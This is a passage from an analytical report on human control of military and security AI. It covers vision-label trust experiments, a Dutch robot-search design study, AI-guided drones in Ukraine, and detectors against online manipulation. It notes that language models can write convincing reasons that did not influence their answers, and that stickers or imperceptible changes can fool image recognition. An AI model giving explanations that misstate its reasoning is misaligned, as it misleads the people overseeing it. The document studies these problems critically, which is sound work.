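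Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some fears about vision AI are premature and some hopes may be unfounded, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. Even that conclusion may be too strong. Wrong labels were as common as right ones, so the labels carried no useful information and ignoring them was sensible. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The experiment didn't test how they would treat a system that is right 95% of the time, where automation bias is a greater danger. It also had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect.

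The trainees would have benefited from reliable help. In the statistical model, trainees shown a wrong label had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when a person in uniform held a rifle, but a 32% chance when that person held an oddly shaped camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera. In the blurred clips, the chance of a correct decision for the camera was 20%.

This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that trainees hesitated to shoot. They base that view on the clear clips, where accuracy was 96% for holding fire and 69% for shooting. Those rates seem to describe how often each kind of decision was right, which would mean almost a third of the shots were mistakes.

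Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

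The cadets changed their answers less often than the comparison group. They changed them more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of well-judged trust, which they think military education may encourage. But they randomised whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser should have been no more accurate than the other. The cadets also scored higher in practice, 77% against 52% for the comparison group, so they had less reason to change their answers.

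Neither experiment tested explanations of specific advice. The Australian labels were advice without reasons, and the West Point cadets learned only how much the adviser had been tested.

### What war adds

An enemy can use an explanation of how software recognises a tank to work out how to hide one. If the screen highlights the gun barrel, anyone who captures the console or obtains its logs knows what to cover. Counterfactual explanations are especially revealing because they describe a change that would alter the result.

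An enemy can also learn by trial and error, varying its methods and noting which ones get through. In a paper on online manipulation, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) model attacker and defender as competing teams of people and AI that each act and then observe the effects. Telling an author why a post was flagged carries a similar risk and raises questions about rights, which a later section covers.

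Designers can keep detailed explanations on a protected server for developers and investigators, and show less on equipment that the enemy might capture. This reduces safety, because an operator with a vaguer explanation may miss more mistakes.

An explanation may also have to leave out classified information. Suppose the software labels a house as a command post mainly because of an intercepted phone call that the operator isn't cleared to know about. If the screen lists only a radio aerial on the roof as evidence, the operator may reject good advice because it looks poorly supported, or accept it for a reason that had little effect on the label. The interface could instead show that a source has been withheld, how old the information is, how much it contributed and which cleared officer has checked it. The operator then has to trust that officer, who must be reachable in time. Before the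 mission, the commander should decide whether such advice can support an attack when nobody is available to check it.

Even an accurate explanation may not help an operator notice that the enemy has fooled the software. If the software mistakes a plywood tank for a real one, the highlights may correctly show that it responded to the turret and gun. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that changes too small to see can also alter the label the software gives an image, and that small stickers on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car. An operator might notice a highlighted sticker, but couldn't see the tiny changes to an image even if they were highlighted. A second sensor helps if the enemy can't fool both in the same way. A plywood tank with a heater inside might fool both a camera and a heat sensor, and the used-car experiment suggests that people would find the sensors' agreement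 persuasive.

An explanation may also misrepresent what the machine did. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled what image-recognition networks had learned and found that some highlighting methods still produced almost the same pictures. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that a system with several sources may rely on only one, while separate explanations for each source make it look as though the system used them all. Language models can also write a convincing reason that had no influence on their answer.

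Developers can check some explanations by changing the input. If the software highlights a rifle barrel as the main reason for a label, covering the barrel in the image should change the label or at least lower the confidence. If neither happens, the interface shouldn't show that explanation to an operator deciding whether to fire.

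## Case study: soldiers and robots searching a damaged building

Van Diggelen and colleagues worked through the early steps of the method, from scenario to requirements, for a robot that does not exist yet. Their customer, the Dutch Ministry of Defence, wants to use autonomous robots and has committed to human control. The researchers wanted to find out whether soldiers would feel in control of these robots and which values mattered to them on such a mission.

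### The robot and the mission

The robot resembles Spot, the dog-like robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It has cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, navigates on its own and recognises what is in an image. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years, in the early 2030s. They assumed it would no longer need constant supervision but would still handle surprises less well than a person.

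The robot carries no weapon, because the ministry does not plan to deploy armed versions. The researchers still thought an ethical analysis was necessary, since similar unarmed police robots have already caused controversy. Critics fear that police will arm them later or use them mostly in already marginalised communities.

The mission takes place in Maresland, a fictional country under attack by a separatist and terrorist group. Foreign troops are there under a fictional UN Security Council resolution. An explosion has damaged a block of flats in a medium-sized town, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, while another covertly gathers intelligence on possible perpetrators and tries to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five robots.

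The researchers then varied the circumstances in which a robot works:

- It stays within a soldier's line of sight.
- It moves out of sight.
- It searches a house semi-autonomously.
- It helps with triage, sorting victims by how urgently they need treatment.
- It loses its network connection.

The researchers deliberately gave the robots no moral reasoning, so that the soldiers would face any dilemma in full. They also had not yet chosen a team design pattern.

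They identified three moral risks in advance: harm to civilians, invasion of privacy and danger to the troops. A heat camera that finds someone under rubble can also reveal who is hiding next door. With both teams at the same site, residents could not easily tell which team a robot belonged to, and some might hide from the rescue robots if they suspected that the robots were gathering intelligence.

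### What the soldiers noticed

Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality, on a treadmill in TNO's laboratory. The session gave the researchers early reactions to the design and gave the soldiers a feel for working with robots a week before a workshop on values.

Several soldiers said that human control was important, but not if it meant more work, such as approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, because they didn't know what it was doing. Identifying friend or foe was difficult too, because a soldier who saw a robot could not be sure that it wasn't hostile.

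The first two concerns are hard to satisfy together. To know what five robots are doing, soldiers have to read information from them, and this takes attention, just as approving requests does. A map of the robots' positions might take only a glance, but five live video feeds could occupy a soldier completely.

### The value map

At the workshop, the same soldiers went through the scenario step by step and named the values at stake. The researchers arranged these values in three layers.

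| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| Mission | Justice, peace, safety and health of citizens and troops, good relations with citizens, privacy, speed, care |
| Robot | Effectiveness, accuracy, reliability, transparency, explicability |
| People and robots working together | Trust, knowledge, agency, awareness of the situation, training and learning, responsibility and accountability |

On the mission layer, the safety of citizens can conflict with the safety of the troops. One soldier remarked that troops who wanted to avoid all danger might as well have stayed at home. Robots change this conflict but do not remove it. Sending a robot up a damaged staircase first protects the soldiers, but an injured resident may wait longer for someone who can stop the bleeding.

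Speed also conflicts with care. One soldier would always put care first, but that would be a poor general instruction because a trapped person can die during a slow search. A planner could instead ask for care where there are signs of a second bomb and speed where a microphone has picked up a voice.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also list good relations with citizens and privacy as values that the soldiers had to balance. Protecting one would often protect the other, since filming people in their bedrooms harms both. Both values conflict more with the intelligence team's task than with each other, because the task requires observing people who have not agreed to it.

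On the other two layers, the soldiers wanted robots to have "professional discretion" but also insisted on limiting them to an auxiliary role. These two demands are difficult to combine, for example in triage. The soldiers expected future robots to detect blood and to measure heart rate with a heat camera, but considered human perception and judgement critical for deciding whom to treat first. They would rely on a robot's advice that someone needed immediate care, or was probably a terrorist, only if they deeply trusted the robot's technical functioning.

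A designer should keep medical advice separate from threat warnings. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. If the screen showed "probable terrorist" beside an injured man's pulse, a medic might leave him until last. The soldier guarding the room may need the warning, but it should not affect the order of treatment.

The soldiers regarded trust as a critical condition for human control. They expected it to grow slowly as the robots improved and as people trained with them, and to disappear quickly after a failure, quoting a Dutch saying that trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback". But trust mainly determines whether soldiers use the robots at all. To control the robots, soldiers also have to resist automation bias and notice when a robot is wrong.

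### From reactions to requirements

Van Diggelen and colleagues turned most of the soldiers' reactions into requirements for the next version of the design. The table's last column adds decisions a designer would still have to make.

| What the soldiers said | Requirement for the next design | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Approving many actions is too much work | Limit the communication load | How many requests per minute are acceptable |
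| They don't know what an unseen robot is doing | Support awareness of its location and activities | How old a position may be before the screen marks the robot as lost |
| They can't tell whether a robot is hostile | The same support for awareness | How to mark friendly robots so that the enemy can't copy or track the signal |
| A robot can't arrest anyone, and its appearance warns the enemy that troops are near | Keep robots together with people | How close they must stay |
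| A covert mission requires silence | Do not use the robot on silent missions | Who decides that a mission must be silent |
| Missions rarely go to plan | Let the robot determine when and how to carry out instructions prepared in advance | Which of those choices are moral decisions |

The requirement for silence has the clearest consequence. The researchers doubted that robots would be quiet enough in eight years, so they excluded them from missions that require silence. That could rule robots out of much of the second team's covert work, even though the researchers wrote the scenario for robots. The early consultation was useful because it identified this limit before anyone had bought the machines.

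Keeping robots and people together is less precisely defined. If "together" means in the same room, soldiers have to enter every dangerous room, and a robot will rarely be out of sight. If it means on the same street, the soldiers won't know what the robot is doing inside the building.

The last requirement in the table is hard to reconcile with the strict rule that machines make no moral decisions. A planner might instruct the robot to leave anyone who has not responded for two minutes and search the next room. A person would then have made the decision in advance, but the robot would still have to judge whether somebody had responded, and a deaf or unconscious resident may not answer a recorded voice. It would be safer to instruct the robot to report every body it detects and leave a marker before moving on.

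The soldiers also pointed out that the robot sees from a height of about 70 centimetres, while a standing person sees from about 180. Van Diggelen and colleagues record this as a shortcoming but derive no specific requirement from it. If a person stands two metres from a wall of rubble one metre high, the rubble hides the first 2.5 metres of floor behind it, but the person can see the floor beyond that. The robot can't see any of that floor over the rubble, however far away it stands. It has a better view under beds and tables, though, so neither viewpoint is enough on its own. Designers could add a camera on a mast, or stop the software from marking a room as searched until somebody has checked what the low camera could not see.

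### The cost of asking permission

Some hypothetical figures, not taken from the study, illustrate the soldiers' complaint about approvals. If five robots each send a request every two minutes, and a soldier needs 20 seconds to look at, understand and answer each one, a single soldier handling them all would spend 100 of every 120 seconds on requests.

| Arrangement | Requests in two minutes | Seconds per request | Share of one soldier's time |
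|---|---|---|---|
| Five robots, a person answers every request | 5 | 20 | 83% |
| Six robots, a person answers every request | 6 | 20 | 100% |
| Five robots, prior instructions settle four requests in five | 1 | 20 | 17% |
| The same, but the remaining requests are harder | 1 | 60 | 50% |

When one soldier handles every request, a team of three effectively has two people left to carry victims. Requests also queue, and if they arrive at random moments, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 seconds before the soldier starts to read one. Unless the designers give urgent requests priority, a request about a bleeding child may wait behind one about a locked cupboard.

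Giving the robots instructions in advance reduces the soldier's workload to about 17% and the average wait to two seconds. For example, the planner could let robots enter any room with an open door but require them to ask before opening a closed one. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest this approach, called prior control, as a way to keep people in control with less communication.

The saving is probably smaller in practice, because written rules can settle the easy requests and leave the hard ones. Deciding whether a robot should leave one victim to look for another takes longer than deciding whether it should open an unlocked storeroom. If the remaining requests take a minute each, the workload rises to 50%. Designers could lower it further by sharing the requests among the three soldiers, but each soldier would then have to judge rooms that someone else has been following.

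Like the jammed surveillance drone, a search robot that loses its connection needs a default action for situations its instructions don't cover. It could stop, or return to the last place it had a signal. Either is usually tolerable for an unarmed robot, although one that stops in a narrow stairwell may block the way out.

TNO has continued to work on this problem. Its web page *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a prototype system for delegating tasks between people and robots, and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control.

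### How much weight the study can bear

Eight people can reveal common problems but may miss rarer ones. If half of all soldiers would notice a certain fault, the chance that none of the eight notices it is less than 1%. If only one soldier in ten would notice it, the chance is about 43%. Van Diggelen and colleagues also report only that "a number of" participants raised the workload problem, so readers cannot tell from the study how widespread the view is.

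The researchers had no comparison group that searched the same building with fewer robots, no robots or more prior instructions, so they can't say how much any feature of the design changed the soldiers' sense of control. They also don't report separate results for the five variants. These would have been especially useful for the variant with lost communications, where control is most difficult.

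All the participants were soldiers. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that this kind of analysis typically also involves ethicists and representatives of civilians, but nobody in the workshop represented the residents. The value map therefore shows residents' privacy only as soldiers imagine it. A resident might have asked what language the robot speaks, who keeps the footage, or how a frightened child would react to a robot coming through the smoke. Firefighters might have raised practical objections that infantry would not think of.

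The soldiers also encountered the robot only in a simulation, where it wouldn't break down unless someone programmed it to. Researchers are still comparing how people behave with virtual and real robots, as the title of *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) suggests.

*Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024) describes a physical test in which Dutch police officers supervised a real Spot robot as it searched a mock drug laboratory of roughly 15 by 20 metres. The robot looked for three hazards by itself. The officers had to take over remotely twice, to handle a bottle of pretend toxic chemical and put it safely in a waste box. Nobody told them beforehand how many hazards or interventions to expect. The control station was in the same room, rather than in a police van or control room as it would be in real use,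 so the test did not cover loss of contact with a distant robot.

The researchers present the TNO study as exploratory work at a very early stage, and its requirements are plausible enough to build and test. The study is much weaker as evidence that the team would be under meaningful human control, because nobody has yet tried the revised design.

### Robots at war in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine already uses ground robots in large numbers. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs through areas where flying drones would destroy an ordinary vehicle. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log as many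 as they can.

Most of these robots have little in common with the one in Maresland. In mid-2025, a captain in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said that each vehicle needed a crew and that the robots had so far reduced the risk but not the number of personnel, according to *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* on the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset. If a crew is two people, five robots need ten operators, whereas the TNO scenario has three soldiers who also search the building themselves.

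Even a well-known armed robot was remotely controlled. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports Ukrainian army officials' claim that one ground robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

Ground robots are beginning to drive autonomously. In UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), soldiers claim to have carried out the world's first combat mission in which a ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. They had first scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D model of it, which rescuers would rarely have for a building that has just exploded. The soldiers see casualty evacuation as the most useful application, but ground robots account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations so far.

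Autonomy has gone further in the air, mainly because of jamming. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a small attack drone with an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 metres. In a test described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot steered the drone with a control stick, selected an old car moving along a dirt road, and let go after a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone then followed the car by itself. Its neural network was trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the company says people select the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone.

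This autonomy is partly intended for the purpose the Dutch soldiers had in mind. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report, says that Ukraine wants to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes and potentially let one person control many systems. In RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей*, arms makers say that most combat systems still leave the decision to fire to a commander or operator.

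Some drones used in Ukraine carry graphics processors that let them identify their targets independently, according to Pierre Vandier, the French admiral who oversees the development of NATO's military capabilities. In his remarks to reporters, covered in an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, he did not say whether a person approves the attack afterwards.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station, where its software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks that it had learned to recognise.

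The evidence is good but incomplete. Drones of this kind lacked antennas for remote control, but that alone proves little because a drone can also fly a programmed route. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that Ukrainian specialists read the code and terrain images on an unencrypted module and believe these show that the drones were trained to attack particular objects. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington still considers the finding unconfirmed.

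### If the robot carried a weapon

Some of the TNO findings would apply to armed robots with little change. Approving a strike probably takes more attention than approving a search, so soldiers' workload would likely be higher. Soldiers would still need to know where the robot is and what it is doing. Telling a friendly robot from a hostile one would become urgent, since a soldier who guesses wrong may be shot or destroy the team's own robot.

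The soldiers' wish for fewer approvals does not carry over so easily to armed robots. They were thinking of a robot that searches, films and reports. If it enters the wrong room, it can usually leave, although its footage may remain on record. A soldier who would let it open doors without permission has not agreed to let it shoot without permission. The value map also has a gap, because an unarmed robot gave the soldiers little reason to discuss surrender or how certain a machine must be that somebody is a combatant. A designer of armed robots would need a new workshop for those questions.

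A search robot that loses contact can stop and wait, whereas a drone with target lock continues its attack, as designed. Under the strict rule described earlier, this may still count as carrying out a human decision, as with the guided torpedo. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Somebody may walk up to the vehicle in that time, and without a link nobody can call off the attack. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

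If the reports about Zaporizhzhia are right, that drone is closer to the mine that waits for a certain sound. People chose the place and the type of object, but nobody chose the particular target while able to see who was near it. More human control would not by itself have made the attack acceptable. An operator who selected the propane tanks by hand would also have endangered everyone at the petrol station, and would have had to justify treating it as a military target.

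Accuracy figures also don't show whether weapons are aimed at the right targets. Kirichenko (2025) writes that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to around 80%. These figures measure how often drones hit what someone aimed at, so a strike on an ambulance would count as accurate if the ambulance was the target.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, so a defender who keeps AI out of decisions will lose to an attacker who doesn't. He sells drones that use AI, but his argument has some force when the target is a fast incoming weapon. It is weaker when the target is a parked truck, which will often still be there after a 20-second check. In a block of flats with residents inside, that check may be the only chance to notice that the person holding a long object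 is a firefighter.

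## Case study: designing a tool against cognitive warfare

A system against online manipulation has to read what citizens write, although nearly all of those citizens have nothing to do with an enemy, whereas a search robot films residents only incidentally. In a 2025 paper, Jurriaan van Diggelen outlined a counter-manipulation system with Eugene Aidman, Jazz Rowa and Julian Vince of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They describe the attacker as an "advanced persistent manipulator", a team of people and machines that works on a chosen target over a long period. The defending system is also a team of people and AI. Van Diggelen and colleagues list its functions and rate the moral risk of each, but do not give a technical design.

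### The rumour after the Bondi Junction stabbings

On 13 April 2024, a man stabbed six people to death at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, before a police inspector shot him dead. The police saw no sign of an ideological motive and thought mental illness was the probable cause. Some social media accounts blamed Muslims. Others wrongly named a Sydney university student as the killer and called him a radical Jew. The student faced online abuse for about 14 hours.

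A pro-Kremlin influencer helped link the student's name to the attack and posted a screenshot of his LinkedIn page. Far-right accounts first blamed Muslims, then shared the student's name and photograph. The television news service 7 News repeated the claim and later attributed its mistake to human error. The student's name appeared about 72,000 times, often in posts that tried to debunk the rumour. A filter that searched only for the name would also have flagged his father's posts on X denying the story.

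Van Diggelen and colleagues treat the episode as cognitive warfare. They cite preliminary forensic work suggesting that one of the early accounts belonged to a larger influence operation, and they see signs of good coordination, but they do not establish who directed it. Many people who spread the rumour seem to have been opportunists or mistaken. This makes the episode an awkward test case for a defence tool. Limiting the tool to foreign manipulators would have excluded the broadcaster, but covering everyone who repeated the claim would have meant policing thousands of ordinary Australians.

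### Two opposing teams

In May 2024, ten experts attended two workshops in Adelaide. Their fields included engineering, cognitive psychology, sociology, international affairs and ethics. In the first workshop, they wrote possible functions on sticky notes, starting with the attacker's, and sorted them into a hierarchy. In the second, they carried out an ethical analysis. The paper does not say whether any of the ten had moderated a platform or belonged to a community that such rumours target.

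The resulting model has two competing teams, whose actions affect social media, citizens, and the physical and institutional world, for example by causing protests. Events in the physical world can also affect social media, as with the Sydney rumour, which began with a real attack. An attacker needs believable authors, people or accounts to spread the message, and some way of measuring its effect. The defender can try to disrupt any of these.

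An attacker has to use a platform as it is, whereas a defender can also press for changes to its design or to the law. After the stabbings, both sides of Australian politics supported the government's planned law on misinformation, but van Diggelen and colleagues note that the attacker may gain if people see such a law as a violation of their freedom.

They group the defender's work under three headings from the Australian Defence Force: shape, deter and respond. All three depend on building an organisation, which includes forming coalitions with other government bodies, citizens and foreign partners. The last column of the table is an addition to their analysis.

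| Heading | Function | Risk rating | Main risk they identify | Does it rely on detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Educate users | Medium | Education may itself manipulate people | No |
| Shape | Gather intelligence | Medium | Invasion of citizens' privacy | No, but it supplies detection |
| Shape | Gatekeeping, or regulating access to platforms | Medium | Too much power for the regulator | Depends on the rule |
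| Deter | Counter-attack | High | Breach of distinction and proportionality | Yes, to identify the attacker |
| Respond | Detect hostile posts, accounts and campaigns | High | Labelling innocent people as offenders | – |
| Respond | Ban or punish authors, take down posts | High | Unjust limits on free speech | Yes |
| Respond | Dampen the spread of posts or offer another account of events | Medium | Bias against vulnerable groups | Yes |
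| Respond | Reward good behaviour | Medium | Bias towards privileged groups | Yes, to find the good behaviour |

Van Diggelen and colleagues base the categories loosely on the EU's AI Act and describe the ratings as initial ideas to start a discussion. They recommend beginning with the medium-risk functions, especially dampening, rewards and education, and using bans and takedowns only when absolutely necessary.

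The last column shows a problem with this advice. A defender must find hostile posts before dampening their spread, so this function, rated medium-risk, depends on one rated high-risk, and any post wrongly identified as hostile is dampened too. Of the three functions they favour, only education avoids this problem. They also list labelling posts among the defender's functions but give it no rating.

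The ratings also leave out how many people a measure affects and whether they know about it. Quietly dampening 10,000 harmless posts could do more damage than wrongly removing ten. An author can complain about a removed post but may assume that a dampened one didn't interest readers. A designer who wants to keep the medium rating for dampening should therefore tell authors about it and give them a way to appeal.

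### Whether a counter-attack deserves a lower rating

Van Diggelen and colleagues give their highest rating, extreme risk, to one attacker function: creating content that uses psychological techniques to manipulate people. They do so because such content bypasses conscious decisions, hides its purpose and exploits people's weaknesses, and because it targets an entire population, contrary to the principle of distinction. They acknowledge, however, that humanitarian law does not yet formally govern cognitive warfare. When the defender does the same thing to deter the enemy, they lower the rating to high because it is part of a counteroffensive.

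Neither reason depends on who attacked first. A fabricated video deceives a civilian just as much if her government struck first. Self-defence can justify a dangerous act, but it doesn't make the act less dangerous, and the table is supposed to rate danger. It would be clearer to give the same conduct the same rating and then argue separately about whether it was necessary.

Perhaps they had milder conduct in mind, since "deter" covers very different acts. A government could publish accurate evidence of a foreign operation under its own name, disable the servers that run the fake accounts, or covertly spread false stories among the other country's citizens. Open publication could reasonably be rated lower than anything the attacker does, because it hides nothing. Covertly spreading false stories belongs in the extreme category.

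Covert operations may also be a poor deterrent. To be deterred, an opponent has to expect retaliation and know who will carry it out, but covert operations are meant to conceal who is behind them. The government could privately warn the opposing leaders, but it still could not keep the false stories from crossing borders and reaching its own citizens.

### Weighing diffuse harm against direct harm

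Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that the attacking team's harm is mostly indirect and spread across society, while the defending team harms identifiable people, such as someone whose account disappears. The attack may cause people to lose trust in institutions, for example, or a divided public to become violent. They find the two kinds of harm hard to balance, but conclude that the attacker's behaviour is entirely unacceptable and that doing nothing could therefore be more unethical than acting.

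The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the wrongness of the attack. It depends on how much of the harm a particular measure would prevent. Removing the rumour about the student after ten minutes might have prevented most of the abuse he received. Removing it after 14 hours would have prevented very little, yet the harm to anyone whose post the moderators removed by mistake would have been much the same.

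Diffuse harms can be weighed in principle. Governments estimate the harm from air pollution by combining people's exposure with the known effect of a given dose, even though doctors can rarely trace a death to a single source. To do the same for manipulation, a defender would need to know how many people saw a message, how far it changed their views, and how far those changes led to violence or distrust. Platforms can count views, and experiments give some idea of the change in opinion, but the link to violence or distrust is mostly guesswork. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures whose direct harms are small and reversible, and it is a better reason to start cautiously than the ratings are.

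The two harms are also less distinct than they seem. The rumour harmed the student directly and personally. Wrongful takedowns have diffuse effects too, because people who see them may stop posting about a subject or stop trusting the authorities.

### What happens to a million posts

To illustrate detection with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

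| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Harmless posts are so much more common than hostile ones that only about 9% of the flagged posts are hostile, even though the detector sounds accurate. If the system automatically removed every flagged post, it would take down more than ten harmless posts for each hostile one.

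At two minutes per post, people would need about 365 hours to review them all. If a million posts arrived every day and each reviewer could do six hours of this work, the defender would need about 61 reviewers a day. Twenty people working at once would take 18 hours to clear the queue, longer than the student's ordeal lasted. Van Diggelen and colleagues also expect a large human workforce to remain necessary.

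Changing the assumptions changes the job considerably.

| Situation | Posts flagged | Share hostile | Hostile posts missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10,940 | 9% | 50 | 365 hours |
| Stricter detector: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,699 | 41% | 300 | 57 hours |
| Original detector in a crisis, with 1% of posts hostile | 19,400 | 49% | 500 | 647 hours |

The stricter detector needs about ten reviewers a day instead of 61, but misses six times as many hostile posts. This choice needs a named owner, like the surrender threshold discussed earlier. The crisis row shows that the workload nearly doubles when a quick answer matters most, so staffing for an average day would fail.

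Reviewers make mistakes too. If they judge 95% of hostile posts and 95% of harmless posts correctly, they will confirm about 900 hostile posts and 500 harmless ones, so more than a third of their confirmed cases will be wrong. A second review of those 1,400 posts would take about 47 hours and, if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, would leave only about 25 harmless posts among the confirmed cases. In practice the errors would overlap, since an ambiguous joke can mislead both reviewers, but a second review still seems a reasonable requirement before a takedown or a ban.

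These figures suggest a division of work in which software groups near-identical posts and puts the fastest-spreading ones at the top of the queue, and people decide whether a post is hostile and what to do about it. Even under the strict rule that machines make no moral decisions, software may remove exact copies of a post that a person has already judged. It should not remove copies with added comments, because many of them will be attempts to debunk the post.

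In the first minutes of a crisis, before anyone has reviewed anything, people can use prior control, which means setting rules in advance. For example, they might decide that the platform will not recommend posts naming a private person as a suspect until someone has checked them or an hour has passed. The rule would also slow down some denials, but it applies to every political side and expires automatically. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that the software may scrutinise some users more than others. They want its explanations to make reviewers think critically, as Miller's evaluative AI is meant to do.

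### How well current detectors work

A false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic for social media, where most posts are short. Detectors of AI-written text typically score each token (a word or word fragment) and average the scores, and the average is less stable when there are few tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long human texts can flag about 12% of human texts a quarter as long. In their tests, the detector Binoculars flagged 29% of ten-token human passages at a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token ones.

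They corrected this by setting a separate threshold for each length, which kept false positives near 5% on average. But Binoculars then caught only about 11% of AI-written passages at ten tokens and 59% at 200. False positive rates also still varied by source. At 50 tokens, another detector flagged 13% of human passages from Wikipedia but fewer than 1% of those from a news collection. Janga and Zhan therefore let the software withhold a verdict when there is too little text to judge, and a counter-manipulation system should have the same option.

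Bots are easier to detect from all of an account's posts than from a single post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and trained detectors on the results. They tested the detectors on an older collection of real Twitter bots. Given one AI-written and one human post, the best detector gave the AI post the higher score about 72% of the time (guessing would get 50%). When the researchers averaged the scores of all posts from each account, the best figure rose to 99%.

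That collection was easy to classify, though, because it predates current language models and consists of bots that had given themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically. A more basic limitation for defence is that detecting AI-written text doesn't identify hostile text. Many people use AI to tidy up their posts, and the influencer in Sydney spread a lie without using AI.

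Other detectors look for accounts that act together. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted fictional AI-written campaigns into real data from 195 Telegram channels about conflicts in the Middle East, so they knew which channels were fake. Traditional detectors, which look for signs such as identical text, found only careless campaigns. Software that compared the meaning of posts found all the busy campaigns, even when they mixed English and Russian, but could not reliably separate quiet ones from ordinary channels.

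A more sensitive setting would catch more of the quiet campaigns, but it would also wrongly flag ordinary channels in particular political communities. For one campaign, it flagged nearly a third of the ordinary channels in some communities and none in another. Some communities were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Ordinary channels can be flagged because those that relay the same news agencies resemble one another even without coordinating. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) similarly attributes matching activity in viral trends mostly to shared emotion or identity.

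In a simulation, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also saw ordinary channels pick up a campaign's story and repeat it in their own words. The detectors flagged many of these channels, but they flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so this is weak evidence that persuaded channels are especially likely to be flagged. There is still a real danger that the defender might punish the people the attacker has deceived.

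A detector can score well in tests and still raise mostly false alarms when hostile accounts are rare. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding, Han and Wang, 2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3% for its detector. F1 combines the share of hostile accounts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose both shares were 87.3% in a test with equal numbers of hostile and ordinary accounts. The detector would then have flagged 12.7% of the ordinary accounts. At the same rates, if only one account in a thousand were hostile, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

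### Prebunking, labels and reduced amplification

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, usually with a harmless example. The defender doesn't have to detect or restrict anyone's posts. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested prebunking on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Participants watched a short video about one of three techniques, or a football video, and then judged a series of posts. One technique was scapegoating, which fits the Sydney rumour well.

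The prebunking videos improved people's ability to recognise manipulation, and 50-second versions worked more consistently than 20-second ones. The effects were small, with standardised differences of roughly 0.08 to 0.38. This means that a randomly chosen person who had watched a video would do better than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% to 61% of the time. A small effect can still be worthwhile for a campaign that reached over 120 million YouTube users, if it lasts and changes what people do. Some of the researchers worked for Google's Jigsaw unit and the non-profit Moonshot, which had helped to make the videos.

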